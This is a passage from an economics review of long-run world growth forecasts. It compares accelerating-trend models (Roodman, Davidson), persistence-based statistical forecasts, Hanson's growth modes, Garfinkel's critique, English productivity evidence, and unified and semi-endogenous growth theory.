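A shortfall with a half-life of only 20 years still delays the date by 13 years, about half the delay from a permanent shortfall. The early years matter most because low growth then slows the rise in output on which further acceleration depends. None of these corrections accounts for the demographic transition, which Davidson treats as a separate reason to expect later dates.

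### Forecasts with persistence but no scale effect

Economists who forecast growth over a century usually model persistence carefully and leave out the scale effect. They use these forecasts mainly in climate policy, where damage from emissions depends on how rich the world will be. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) presents one of the most detailed such models, using income per person in 113 countries over up to 118 years (1900 to 2017).

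They first removed business cycles and other movements shorter than about 15 years by fitting smooth curves to each country's data. For a country with a complete record, this reduces 118 yearly figures to 17 numbers that describe its long-run path. They then split each country's income into a global component, shared by all countries, and the country's own position relative to it. Over the period with data, the global component closely follows average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

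Growth in the global component has a slowly changing trend, m:

mₜ = (1 − ρ)·μ + ρ·mₜ₋₁ + new random shock

The constant μ is the average growth rate over the very long run, and the coefficient ρ determines how slowly trend growth returns to it. Müller and colleagues assumed in advance that the half-life of deviations from μ is between 50 and 150 years. With a half-life of a century, if trend growth is one percentage point below average today, it is expected to be half a point below average a century from now. Such slow reversion allows for long swings like those in the OECD, where income per person grew by 1.2% a year in 1901–1930, 2.9% in 1961–1990 and 1.4% in 1991–2017.

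The median forecast for growth in world income per person over the next hundred years is 2.0% a year, and the middle 67% of outcomes runs from 1.1% to 3.0%. At the median rate, income per person in 2100 would be about five times its 2017 level. Across the range, it would be between two and a half and twelve times that level. Population growth would probably add less than a percentage point a year to growth in total output.

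Müller and colleagues checked the model by forecasting from data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997. In all six forecasts of the global component, actual growth fell below the median, between the 20th and 41st percentiles. The forecasts overlap in time, so this is weak evidence of bias. But it suggests that even a model with persistence and no scale effect would have somewhat overpredicted growth in rich countries.

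Economists' expectations are similar. In a survey published in 2018, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus asked experts about growth in world income per person to 2100. Davidson reports that each expert gave a median and other percentiles for average growth, and that the combined answers fitted a bell curve with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12%. This puts the middle two-thirds of the curve between about 1.0% and 3.2%, and the middle 80% between 0.6% and 3.5%. The survey has no equation for changes in trend growth, so any allowance for them comes from the experts' judgement. Davidson found that two statistical forecasts of the same type as Müller and colleagues' gave about 2% with a standard deviation of about 1%, so the experts' range is slightly wider.

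| Forecast | Persistence | Scale effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | None | Yes | Median year of 30% growth in output: 2043 |
| Davidson's growth multiplier | Permanent | Through past multipliers | Median 2093, about 15% never |
| Müller and colleagues | Half-life of 50 to 150 years | None | 2.0% a year per person (1.1% to 3.0%) |
| 2018 expert survey | By judgement | By judgement | 2.1% a year per person (1.0% to 3.2%) |

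The statistical models put practically no probability on explosive growth because they assume that μ is constant, which places growth of 30% more than 25 standard deviations above the mean. They therefore aren't evidence that growth won't accelerate, just as a model with a fixed positive B isn't evidence that it will.

The survey is better evidence because experts could allow for a break in the trend. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. But the survey showed them growth data only for the twentieth century, did not mention the longer acceleration, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. On average, the experts rated their own expertise 6 out of 10.

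### What a combined model would need

Davidson thinks it should be possible to add a scale effect to a statistical model of this type. In its simplest form, yearly growth would be

s·Y^B + mₜ + short-lived noise

where mₜ is a persistent deviation that fades towards zero. If B is zero, the first term is constant and the model resembles conventional forecasts. If mₜ is always zero, it resembles Roodman's. The data could then, in principle, determine how much of each feature to include.

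Such a model would lose the convenient exact solution of Roodman's equation. Its forecasts would depend on both the level of output and the current deviation, but the deviation is never observed directly. A modeller would have to infer it from past growth, probably by simulating many possible histories. Müller and colleagues can use simpler formulas because their model is linear, which it would not be if growth depended on a power of output.

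The modeller would also have to decide whether deviations are proportional to trend growth or fixed in percentage points. This choice affects the forecast as much as persistence does. If growth stays at half its trend rate forever, it reaches 30% in 2065, as in the table above. If it instead stays 3.6 percentage points below trend forever, it reaches 30% in 2049, because a fixed gap matters little once the trend rate is high. World growth has been below trend for only a few decades, which is too short a time to distinguish between the two.

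The larger problem is that persistence and a scale effect can explain the same events. A century of rising growth could result from a larger economy or from a series of persistent favourable shocks. The slower growth since 1973 could result from a persistent unfavourable shock, which will eventually fade, or from a weaker scale effect.

Data since 1900 are unlikely to settle how large the persistent swings in global growth are. Müller and colleagues found that their data contained almost no information about this. Before looking at the data, they assumed a typical size of about one percentage point, and their estimates afterwards were nearly the same. Their estimates of the half-life hardly changed either. Using 113 countries does not help much here, because they all share one global component and there is only one history of it to observe. Allowing for larger swings widened the 67% range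 for world growth to between 0.7% and 3.1%, while allowing for smaller ones narrowed it to between 1.5% and 2.9%.

Davidson suspects that a combined model fitted only to data since 1900 would imply that growth is very probably subexponential, with a small chance that it is slightly superexponential. Explosive growth would then be unlikely, though not as unlikely as in the conventional models.

Older data would help to estimate B, since output changed much more over twelve thousand years, but they contain little information about persistence over decades. Many early observations are a century or more apart, and a shock with a half-life of 20 years loses 97% of its effect in a century. Errors in the series would also distort the estimates, because interpolation makes neighbouring growth rates look more alike than they were, while an error in a single population figure makes them look more different.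 A combined model would therefore have to estimate the scale effect mostly from ancient data and persistence mostly from modern data, and assume that both worked the same way throughout. The half-life would still be largely a matter of judgement. In the simple calculation above, the choice between a half-life of 20 years and a permanent shortfall moves the date of 30% growth by 14 years.

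## One trend or several growth eras

A persistent shock can hold growth above or below its trend for decades. In the main alternative to a single accelerating trend, changes in growth last much longer. The growth rate stays roughly constant for thousands of years, then rises to a far higher rate in a rare transition and stays there. Within each of these eras, a larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one.

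### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson models world output as a sum of exponential terms:

output = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Hanson models output as a sum of terms he calls growth modes, each with a starting size c and a doubling time D. A fast-growing mode that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time, then outgrows all the others within a few doublings. Hanson fitted the sum to 54 estimates of output from 2 million BCE to 2000, most of them DeLong's.

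He also tried a more flexible way of combining two modes, x and y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger value makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time in the plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time in the flexible version | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | Start of data | 224,000 years | Start of data |
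| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | Not needed | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not match the unnamed mode to anything in history. He thinks it mainly serves to slow the change from farming to industry, which is too gradual for a plain sum of three terms to fit. He prefers the flexible version, which omits this mode. Its estimate of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The estimate is only 0.094 for the switch to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farm tools.

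Because a is so small, the industrial transition is very long. Growth in the flexible version is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and with Hanson's estimates the weight on industry rises from 10% around 1806 to 90% around 2234. Growth would speed up steadily over those four centuries, much as it would on a smooth trend. The last two centuries of data therefore do little to distinguish this version of the era account from a single smooth trend.

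### Extrapolating to a next era

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes did. In the flexible version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming and 145 from farming to industry. He adds a third case from before the human economy, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 150 times as long as a doubling under hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

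The three results agree closely but rest on little evidence. Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not output, and without it there are only two transitions. One of those depends on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never come near. The plain sum gives a much wider range for the next mode's doubling time, from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but describes this as only weakly suggested.

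The date of the next transition is even harder to estimate. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as the guide gives 2072, and counting doublings of the mode itself instead of total output gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

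Roodman objects that, taken literally, the sum of exponentials implies that every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, and that each took a different length of time to become measurable. Growth would then depend on the date, not on the state of the economy. Hanson does suggest a remedy. A new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or the number of chances to discover one may rise with size. Either version brings back a scale effect, but through occasional jumps.

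### Garfinkel's case against smooth acceleration

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel examined the claim that growth rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He first questions the data. He considers most figures before 1500 close to guesses and thinks even later ones are weak, recalling that estimates of China's population in the 1970s differed by up to 15%. In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) calls his own long-run numbers "my guesses".

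Garfinkel also argues that a positive estimate of B in Kremer's regressions over the whole record confirms that growth rose, which everyone accepts, but does not show that it had been rising all along. Suppose there was no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. A regression of growth on size would still find a positive B, because the high growth rates all come from the period when the economy was large.

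Garfinkel tested the power law without the industrial era. He fitted it to Kremer-style population data starting in 10,000 BCE and extended the sample one observation at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the sample reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

Giving longer intervals more weight, as Kremer did, makes B significantly positive for most of the record. But that result comes mainly from one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Whether to exclude that observation is debatable, because growth would also change with the arrival of farming if history were a series of distinct growth eras.

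An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 gives little reason to prefer constant growth to acceleration. Roodman's estimate for population, 0.558 with a standard error of 0.068, is just above that interval, so these data are almost as compatible with a moderate scale effect as with none. Garfinkel himself gives the regressions little weight because of the poor quality of the figures.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence from outside the population atlas, using counts of radiocarbon-dated bones, charcoal and other remains. Most of the regional graphs he saw have a short, steep rise, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by flat or falling numbers, unlike the pattern expected from smooth acceleration. However, such counts are only a rough guide to population, and he put the chance that the data are useless for this purpose at about one in three.

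Garfinkel's positive case for an industrial break comes mostly from history. China had perhaps thirty times Britain's population in the eighteenth century and was similarly advanced, but most of the key inventions came from Britain. If population drives invention, the take-off would more likely have begun in China. Modern countries also differ enormously in growth for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history, so institutions can hold growth down for decades. Garfinkel thinks some such barrier may have held back every country before the Industrial Revolution.

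### Above zero, or equal to one?

Roodman objected that what matters is whether B exceeds zero, not whether it equals 1, and Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. Garfinkel had moved to testing B > 0 for the population figures but kept B = 1 for the radiocarbon graphs, which are too rough to distinguish a weak scale effect from none. He conceded that mixing the two tests could mislead readers.

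But he did not think it saved the view that growth accelerated smoothly. A forecaster extrapolating the trend should use all the data, including the industrial era, but someone testing whether population growth caused the industrial take-off needs to know whether growth was already rising beforehand, and the early data matter most for that. Roodman answered that economists had applied the same theory to modern growth before Kremer extended it to prehistory, so it can be tested on modern data too.

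The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth account on other grounds. He agreed that the population figures for the first 1,500 years CE are too poor to establish acceleration, but thought this only removed evidence and did not favor either account. He also preferred comparing averages over long periods to running a regression on noisy data from short ones.

In Roodman's population figures, the evidence for pre-industrial acceleration depends greatly on the cut-off year. If population had grown at its 1–1700 rate for the ten thousand years before the year 1, it would have risen about 1,800-fold. In the figures it rose 42-fold, which looks like strong acceleration. If the population in the year 1 was 50% larger than the figures show, an error large enough to erase the acceleration up to 1500, the two numbers become 170 and 63, so some acceleration remains. The case for pre-industrial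 acceleration therefore relies heavily on the two centuries after 1500, when maize and potatoes from the Americas were spreading through Europe and Asia. Garfinkel regards that as a one-off event, but a supporter of the smooth trend can reply that the ships that carried the crops were themselves a product of growth.

Roodman also conceded that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he knew of no simple equation that produces such episodes.

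### When growth began in England

Evidence from a single well-documented country avoids the guesswork in world totals. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, meaning how much people could produce with a given amount of land and labour. Their starting point is that land is fixed, so a larger population lowers wages unless productivity rises:

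ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − α·ln(population)

The Black Death provides an estimate of α because it reduced the population suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s gives α = 0.70, so a 10% fall in population raises wages by about 7%. Changes in wages that population doesn't explain are then attributed to productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, plagues cut England's population in half and real wages rose sharply. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity grew little in between, since otherwise the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

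In the fuller model, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The 1600 date is uncertain. In a simpler version of the model, there is only a 60% probability that the change came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680.

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates show a long stagnation followed by two upward steps in growth, but their model assumes the steps. It has constant average growth within each period, a break fixed at 1810, and one earlier break somewhere between 1550 and 1800. It estimates the date of the earlier break without testing whether growth changed in steps at all. When they split the years after 1600 more finely in the simpler version, growth was 3.2% a decade to 1640, 4.2% to 1680 and 4.5% to 1810, which could equally be a gradual rise.

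The stagnation before 1600 does not settle the question either. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which in this framework implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, well within the −1% to 2% range that the English data allow. Such growth would have raised productivity by only about 15% between 1250 and 1600, too little to detect given the plagues and imperfect wage records.

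The size of the industrial break depends on how the model treats land. In the simpler version, productivity growth jumps to 19% a decade after 1810. But steam power made land less important, because people no longer needed fields and forests for most of their energy. When the model allows for this, the figure falls to 5%, and the changing role of land accounts for much of the faster growth in output. The smaller break in productivity therefore reflects a change in how the economy worked, which is roughly what Garfinkel means by a transition.

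The estimates also changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces the first abstract, which put growth after 1600 at 4% a decade. The 2023 draft lowered this to 3%, and the version published in 2025 to 2%. Every version has growth starting in 1600, with none before. Rival series differ more than these drafts do. One by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Robert Allen's estimates for farming alone show a rise of 162% between 1500 and 1850.

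### Surges that faded

Earlier economies also had long periods of fast growth. According to the population atlas, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese income per person in 1000 matched England's in 1700, and a claim that China produced about as much iron and steel in 1000 as Europe did in 1700. The surge ended without an industrial revolution. China's population grew rapidly again in the eighteenth century, but by one set of estimates, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and the industrial sector shrank by half.

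The English results help explain how such surges could last so long. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded slowly to higher incomes and took more than a century to recover half the loss from a plague. A few centuries of modest productivity growth could therefore raise wages to several times their level in other periods, and wages would then take centuries to fall back.

Long surges and declines fit either account, since they could be fluctuations around a rising trend or around a constant rate that rose only when some barrier was removed. They count most clearly against the independent shocks in Roodman's model, because they add to the evidence that good growth in one century tended to continue into the next. They also make it risky to infer a new era from one or two fast centuries, because someone in China in 1200 could have made the same inference and been wrong.

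The economic historian Anton Howes noted in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of its industry. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most output came from farms. Growth in total output could therefore appear to accelerate suddenly once manufacturing became a large share of the economy, even if invention had been speeding up smoothly for centuries.

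### Comparing the two accounts fairly

A close fit is weak evidence by itself. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* includes a simple hyperbola that accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world output between AD 1 and 1973, but the curve reaches infinity in 1987. Hanson's sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but it has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a doubling time for each exponential), while the hyperbola has only two or three.

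The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for comparing statistical models, penalizes each extra parameter. It favours adding one only if that makes the data more probable by a factor of at least the square root of the number of observations, which is about 6 for the 35 steps in Roodman's preferred series. His equation has four parameters. A model with three growth rates, two transition dates and one strength of shocks has six, so it would have to make the record about 35 times as probable as his does. If each era also had its own strength of shocks, the model would have eight parameters and the required factor would be about 1,200. Even these thresholds are lenient, because searching the whole record for the best transition dates gives a modeller more freedom than the parameter count suggests.

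Hanson's sum of exponentials would still clearly beat the hyperbola after such a penalty. But the hyperbola is a weak comparison because it depends only on the date, so a shock such as a plague has no lasting effect on the path it predicts. A fair comparison would include shocks with lasting effects in both models and make the same allowance for errors in the data.

Forecasting periods left out of the fitted data is a harder test. Using only data up to 1900, Hanson's plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The flexible version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. His forecasts for the years since 2000 can be compared with one from Roodman's model fitted to data ending in the same year.

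| Model, using data to about 2000 | Output in 2019 relative to 2000 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's plain sum | 2.4 times |
| Hanson's flexible version | 2.7 times |
| Smooth curve matching Roodman's median explosion date | 5 times |
| Actual | 2.0 times |

Hanson's series includes DeLong's correction for new goods, and adding the same correction would raise the actual figure to about 2.3. Both of his versions did far better than the accelerating curve. But the period contained no transition, so any model with nearly constant growth would have done well.

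Growth between 1700 and 1820 is evidence for a single accelerating trend. Output grew by about 0.08% a year between 1 and 1500. At that rate it would have risen by 10% between 1700 and 1820, but it rose by 87%. When Roodman fitted his model to data ending in 1700, output in 1820 was high but not extraordinary, with a p-value of about 0.1. To compete with his model at forecasting such growth, an era model needs an explicit probability of a transition in each period, because otherwise it can only describe jumps that have already happened.

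Noise around a smooth trend might look like a series of eras. To test this, a modeller could simulate thousands of histories from the smooth model, sample them at the dates in the real data, add realistic errors and fit an era model to each. If the era model often fits better than the smooth one by as much as it does on the real data, the better fit on the real data is weak evidence for distinct eras. The modeller should also simulate histories with true eras and check how often they show a convincing scale effect.

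Neither Garfinkel's review nor Roodman's paper contains this comparison. Christiano reported that when he fitted two unrelated curves to histories generated by smooth stochastic models, the fit often looked good. Roodman's tests, however, found runs of high and low growth that independent shocks rarely produce. Shocks that lasted for centuries could produce them, but with data from only one world, it would be very hard to distinguish a smooth trend with such shocks from a series of eras.

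### The chance of another acceleration

If the smooth trend holds, further acceleration is close to certain and only its timing is in doubt. Acceleration is less certain under the era account, because growth could stay at its present rate for a very long time. One commenter on Garfinkel's review suggested that growth might fall back towards zero if people have already made most of the possible transformative inventions.

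The forecast then depends on whether one counts chances for a transition by doublings of output or by years. Hanson's data contain two transitions in about 26 doublings. If a transition is equally likely in each doubling, and output grows by 3% a year, the probability of another by 2100 is about one in five. Counting by years, two transitions in the twelve thousand years since farming began imply a probability of about 1%. Christiano prefers to count by doublings because past accelerations came sooner as growth rose. That seems better if people find new ways to grow by producing and experimenting, but it assumes part of the disputed scale effect.

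Garfinkel thought that even someone fully convinced of the era account should put the chance of at least one more jump eventually happening above 50%. This is lower than the smooth trend implies, but it is still not a forecast of stable growth. Davidson makes the related argument that because growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, a forecaster should allow some probability that it will do so again.

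Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute in Cold Takes. His best guess was that the historical record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he was far from confident and thought better data might reveal a mixture of smooth acceleration and distinct eras. If the data favored distinct eras, he would turn to Hanson's extrapolation, which also points to a dramatic acceleration this century, though the acceleration might not reach physical limits until some way into the next century. He found that forecast less straightforward than Roodman's because there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a regular pattern.

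## Theories that explain stagnation, take-off and slowdown

The single trend and the sequence of eras describe how fast the world economy grew, but not why its growth rate changed. Growth theory offers several explanations. Its models divide output into contributions from people, land, technology and capital, and specify how each responds to the others. A change in just one of these responses can make growth speed up or slow down.

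### How extra output became extra people

In the Malthusian account of stagnation, the supply of land is fixed, and births and deaths depend on income. Suppose output is technology times population to the power of two-thirds, and a better plough raises technology by 10%. Income per person rises by 10% at first. Better-fed parents then raise more surviving children, each extra worker adds less output than the last, and income per person falls. It returns to its old level once population and total output have both risen by 33%.

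A plague has the opposite effect. If half the population dies, output falls by 37% and income per survivor rises by 26%. Population then recovers, so output grows unusually fast for a while. In Roodman's equation, by contrast, an economy that has shrunk by 37% has a trend growth rate about 22% lower than before. The two models therefore differ even on whether growth speeds up or slows down in the years after a plague.

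A one-variable model can't represent this mechanism because output alone doesn't determine what happens next. An output of $100 billion could come from 250 million people with $400 each or from 200 million with $500 each. In the first case, population may be steady, while in the second it is probably growing and pushing income per person back down.

Roodman acknowledges that his model also lacks the stability of a Malthusian economy. With technology unchanged, a Malthusian economy returns to its old size after a disturbance, so it can stay almost the same size for thousands of years. Roodman's equation would need a negative B to behave this way, because growth must slow when the economy is too large and speed up when it is too small, but it needs a positive B to produce a take-off.

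Kremer's assumption that income stays at subsistence is reasonable for most of the historical record, but it rules out the rise in income after 1800, which most needs explaining.

### Three models of take-off

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil published the best-known model of the whole sequence in 2000 and called their approach unified growth theory. In the model, parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. When technology changes slowly, education brings little benefit, so parents use any extra income to raise more children. A larger population produces more ideas, which gradually speeds up technological change. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make education worthwhile, because educated workers cope better with unfamiliar methods. Educated workers also invent more, which speeds up technological change further.

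In Galor and Weil's model, families at first spend their higher incomes on both more children and more schooling. As the return to schooling keeps rising, they have fewer children and educate them better. This is the demographic transition, the shift to low fertility as societies grow richer. The same equations produce stagnation, take-off and falling fertility, with no outside event to trigger them. Galor and Weil studied the general behaviour of these equations and did not fit them to data, so their work shows that such a sequence is possible but not when it would happen.

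Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a simpler explanation in 2002. Their model economy has two ways of producing the same good. One resembles farming and needs land, while the other resembles industry and needs only labour and capital. Both improve at rates that the modeller chooses. The industrial method is so unproductive at first that nobody uses it, and Malthusian forces keep incomes flat. Once the industrial method becomes profitable, firms switch to it, land no longer limits production, and incomes start to rise.

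Hansen and Prescott chose their parameters to match English conditions before 1800 and the growth of industrial economies since the Second World War. Population has no effect on invention in their model, so growth settles at a steady rate after the economy switches to the industrial method. The model explains why the take-off was sudden, but it does not explain where the technology came from, because they assume that the industrial method improves steadily from the beginning.

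Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, final version 2001) went furthest in matching a model of this kind to the historical record. People in the model divide their time between work and raising children, and a share of the workers look for new ideas. Death rates fall as consumption rises. Birth rates first rise, because parents can more easily afford necessities and children, and later fall, because time away from work costs more when wages are high. With Jones's estimates, population growth depends on consumption as follows.

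| Yearly consumption per person (1990 $) | Population growth per year |
|---|---|
| 250 | −0.05% |
| 948 | 1.05% |
| 2,792 | 1.8% |
| 4,533 | 1.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | −0.04% |

The middle three rows closely match actual world growth rates between 1875 and 1990. The figures for the poorest and richest societies are based on what Jones calls rough guesses.

The simulation starts in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people. With constant parameters, it produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise in population and income, although its population is consistently too large. Jones then added shocks until the simulated population matched Kremer's series exactly. When actual population grew, he calculated what share of output society must have paid to inventors to produce enough new ideas. When it stagnated or fell, he lowered productivity, by as much as 32% in the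 fourteenth century. In this version, population grows about fifty-fold between 25,000 BCE and the year 1, while consumption rises only from $270 to $298.

Jones's simulation produces about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in its first fifteen thousand years. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and the help researchers get from earlier discoveries for a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from larger payments to inventors, which Jones links to patents and better property rights in general. When he keeps these payments at their nineteenth-century share of output, the industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later.

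Jones inferred the factor of 245 from what the model needed to fit the population data, rather than from measurements of property rights. It therefore includes the effects of everything else that influenced population but is missing from the model, such as medicine. Death rates in the model depend only on consumption, but vaccines and antibiotics reduced deaths in many countries that were still poor. The model can account for the resulting population growth only by assuming more invention and higher payments for it.

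In the model, the slowdown also comes too late. Simulated population growth peaks in 2025, almost sixty years after the actual peak, and world population levels off at more than 25 billion. Growth in consumption per person peaks around 2125, whereas actual growth in world income per person was fastest in the 1960s. Jones said the predictions should not be taken seriously, but they show that a model can match the population record exactly up to 2000 and still be far off afterward.

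### Semi-endogenous growth

Jones's equation for new ideas belongs to a family called semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, research produces technology, but each advance makes the next one harder, so steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers. A simple version is

growth rate of technology = r·L ÷ A^θ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and r is a constant. The exponent θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If θ is 2, doubling the level of technology makes a given percentage improvement four times as hard.

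Suppose that θ is 2 and that a million researchers initially improve technology by 1% a year. The next table compares three cases: the number of researchers grows just fast enough to keep technology improving by 1% a year, remains a fixed share of a Malthusian population, or stays at a million. The Malthusian case uses the plough example's production formula, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

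| Technology | Researchers needed for 1% growth | Researchers in a Malthusian population | Growth in the Malthusian case | Growth with a million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4 million | 8 million | 2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 64 million | 4% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 64 million | 512 million | 8% | 0.02% |

In the Malthusian case, more ideas produce more output, more output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. The number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research, so growth accelerates. If population stops responding to output, steady growth in technology equals the growth rate of researchers divided by θ. When θ is 2 and the number of researchers grows at 2% a year, it quadruples in the 70 years that technology takes to double, and technology keeps growing at 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing,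 technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

The same equation can therefore produce both ancient acceleration and modern steady growth. Davidson dates the break in the feedback to around 1880, when fertility in the leading economies began to fall even though incomes were rising. The growth rate of income per person in those economies stopped rising soon afterwards. The break came much later for the world as a whole. Roodman reports that average fertility fell from 4.97 children per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Growth in both population and output peaked in the 1960s. Population growth has since fallen by about one percentage point and output growth by about one and a half, so slower population growth could directly account for most of the slowdown in output.

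Davidson concludes that semi-endogenous models are a better basis for extrapolation than Roodman's, and puts the probability that they explain the recent period of steady growth at about 75%. Roodman's one-variable equation does not include population, but the feedback it measures over twelve thousand years probably ran largely through population growth. Davidson would trust its forecasts again if population once more depended on output, or if something else that output can buy, such as advanced AI, took over human work.

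As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, so Davidson expects semi-endogenous models to predict falling growth in income per person.

### The American objection

The United States does not fit this theory well. Population growth there fell by a factor of four between the 1820s and the 2010s, while income per person kept growing steadily. Roodman calls population growth a sensible candidate for the ultimate source of steady growth, but argues that steady income growth needs another explanation if population growth was not steady. Without one, he finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a long slowdown.

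Supporters of the theory can reply that the relevant number is that of researchers, and that Americans also use ideas from abroad. The number of researchers can grow much faster than the population if a growing share of people do research. To make up for a fall in population growth from 2.9% to 0.7%, that share would have to rise by about 2.2% a year, or roughly ninefold in a century, which is possible when the share is small. In Jones's simulation, the share rises from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth.

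This reply explains how growth could have stayed steady, but only by something of a coincidence, because the research share had to rise at about the right speed to offset slower population growth. It also implies that steady growth can't last, since the share can't keep rising ninefold every century. If the number of researchers started to grow by only 0.7% a year, like the American population in the 2010s, and θ were 3.1, growth in technology would fall from 1% a year to about 0.6% after thirty years and eventually to 0.2%.

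Davidson considers another explanation of steady growth, by the economist Pietro Peretto, which does not depend on population growing at a constant rate. In Peretto's 2020 model, research would make growth accelerate, but high profits attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Firms enter at just the rate that keeps growth steady. Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. The model still leads him to give steady growth a little more weight, since some other balancing force might exist.

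### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that θ is large. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity in the industry has fallen by about 95%. Bloom and colleagues also found declines across a range of industries, products and firms.

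Falling research productivity does not slow growth if research effort rises fast enough to offset it. Bloom and colleagues attribute continued exponential growth to large increases in research effort.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. If the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for forty years, it rises about a millionfold, and so does the number of transistors added each year. The number of researchers also grows, but the yearly gain per researcher is still more than 50,000 times as large as at the start. Percentages are the natural choice for studying what it takes to sustain exponential growth, but they don't show that a modern chip designer achieves less than one did in 1971.

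Bloom and colleagues estimated θ at 3.1 for the whole American economy. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to approximate the number of researchers. Roodman instead adjusted the same spending for consumer prices, because research in his model uses output and not labour, and this raised θ to 4.0. In his notation, the return to research is φ = 1 − θ, which gives his figure of −3. The value of about 0.2 from the long-run fit has a standard error of 0.18.

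These estimates are far apart, but both are compatible with accelerating growth. Even if research gets harder, a growing economy can spend more on it. Whether growth accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on how many of the economy's inputs grow with output. The next table applies Roodman's production formula to three cases. Growth tends to accelerate if φ is above the threshold.

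| Conditions | Threshold for φ | With φ = −3 | With φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources count for 10% of production, and population responds to output | −9 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Natural resources count for a third, and population responds | −2 | Slows | Accelerates |
| Natural resources count for 10%, and population does not respond | About −1.6 | Slows | Accelerates |

The choice between −3 and 0.2 therefore matters most for the present. Both values lead to acceleration in the first row, which is Roodman's own illustration, but only 0.2 does in the last row, which resembles the world since the demographic transition. The middle row is closer to a farming society, and Jones and Kremer both used a land share of one-third. If research had always been as hard as the modern American data suggest, growth in such a society would not have accelerated. Growth did accelerate,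 so either research was easier in the past or land mattered less than these models assume.

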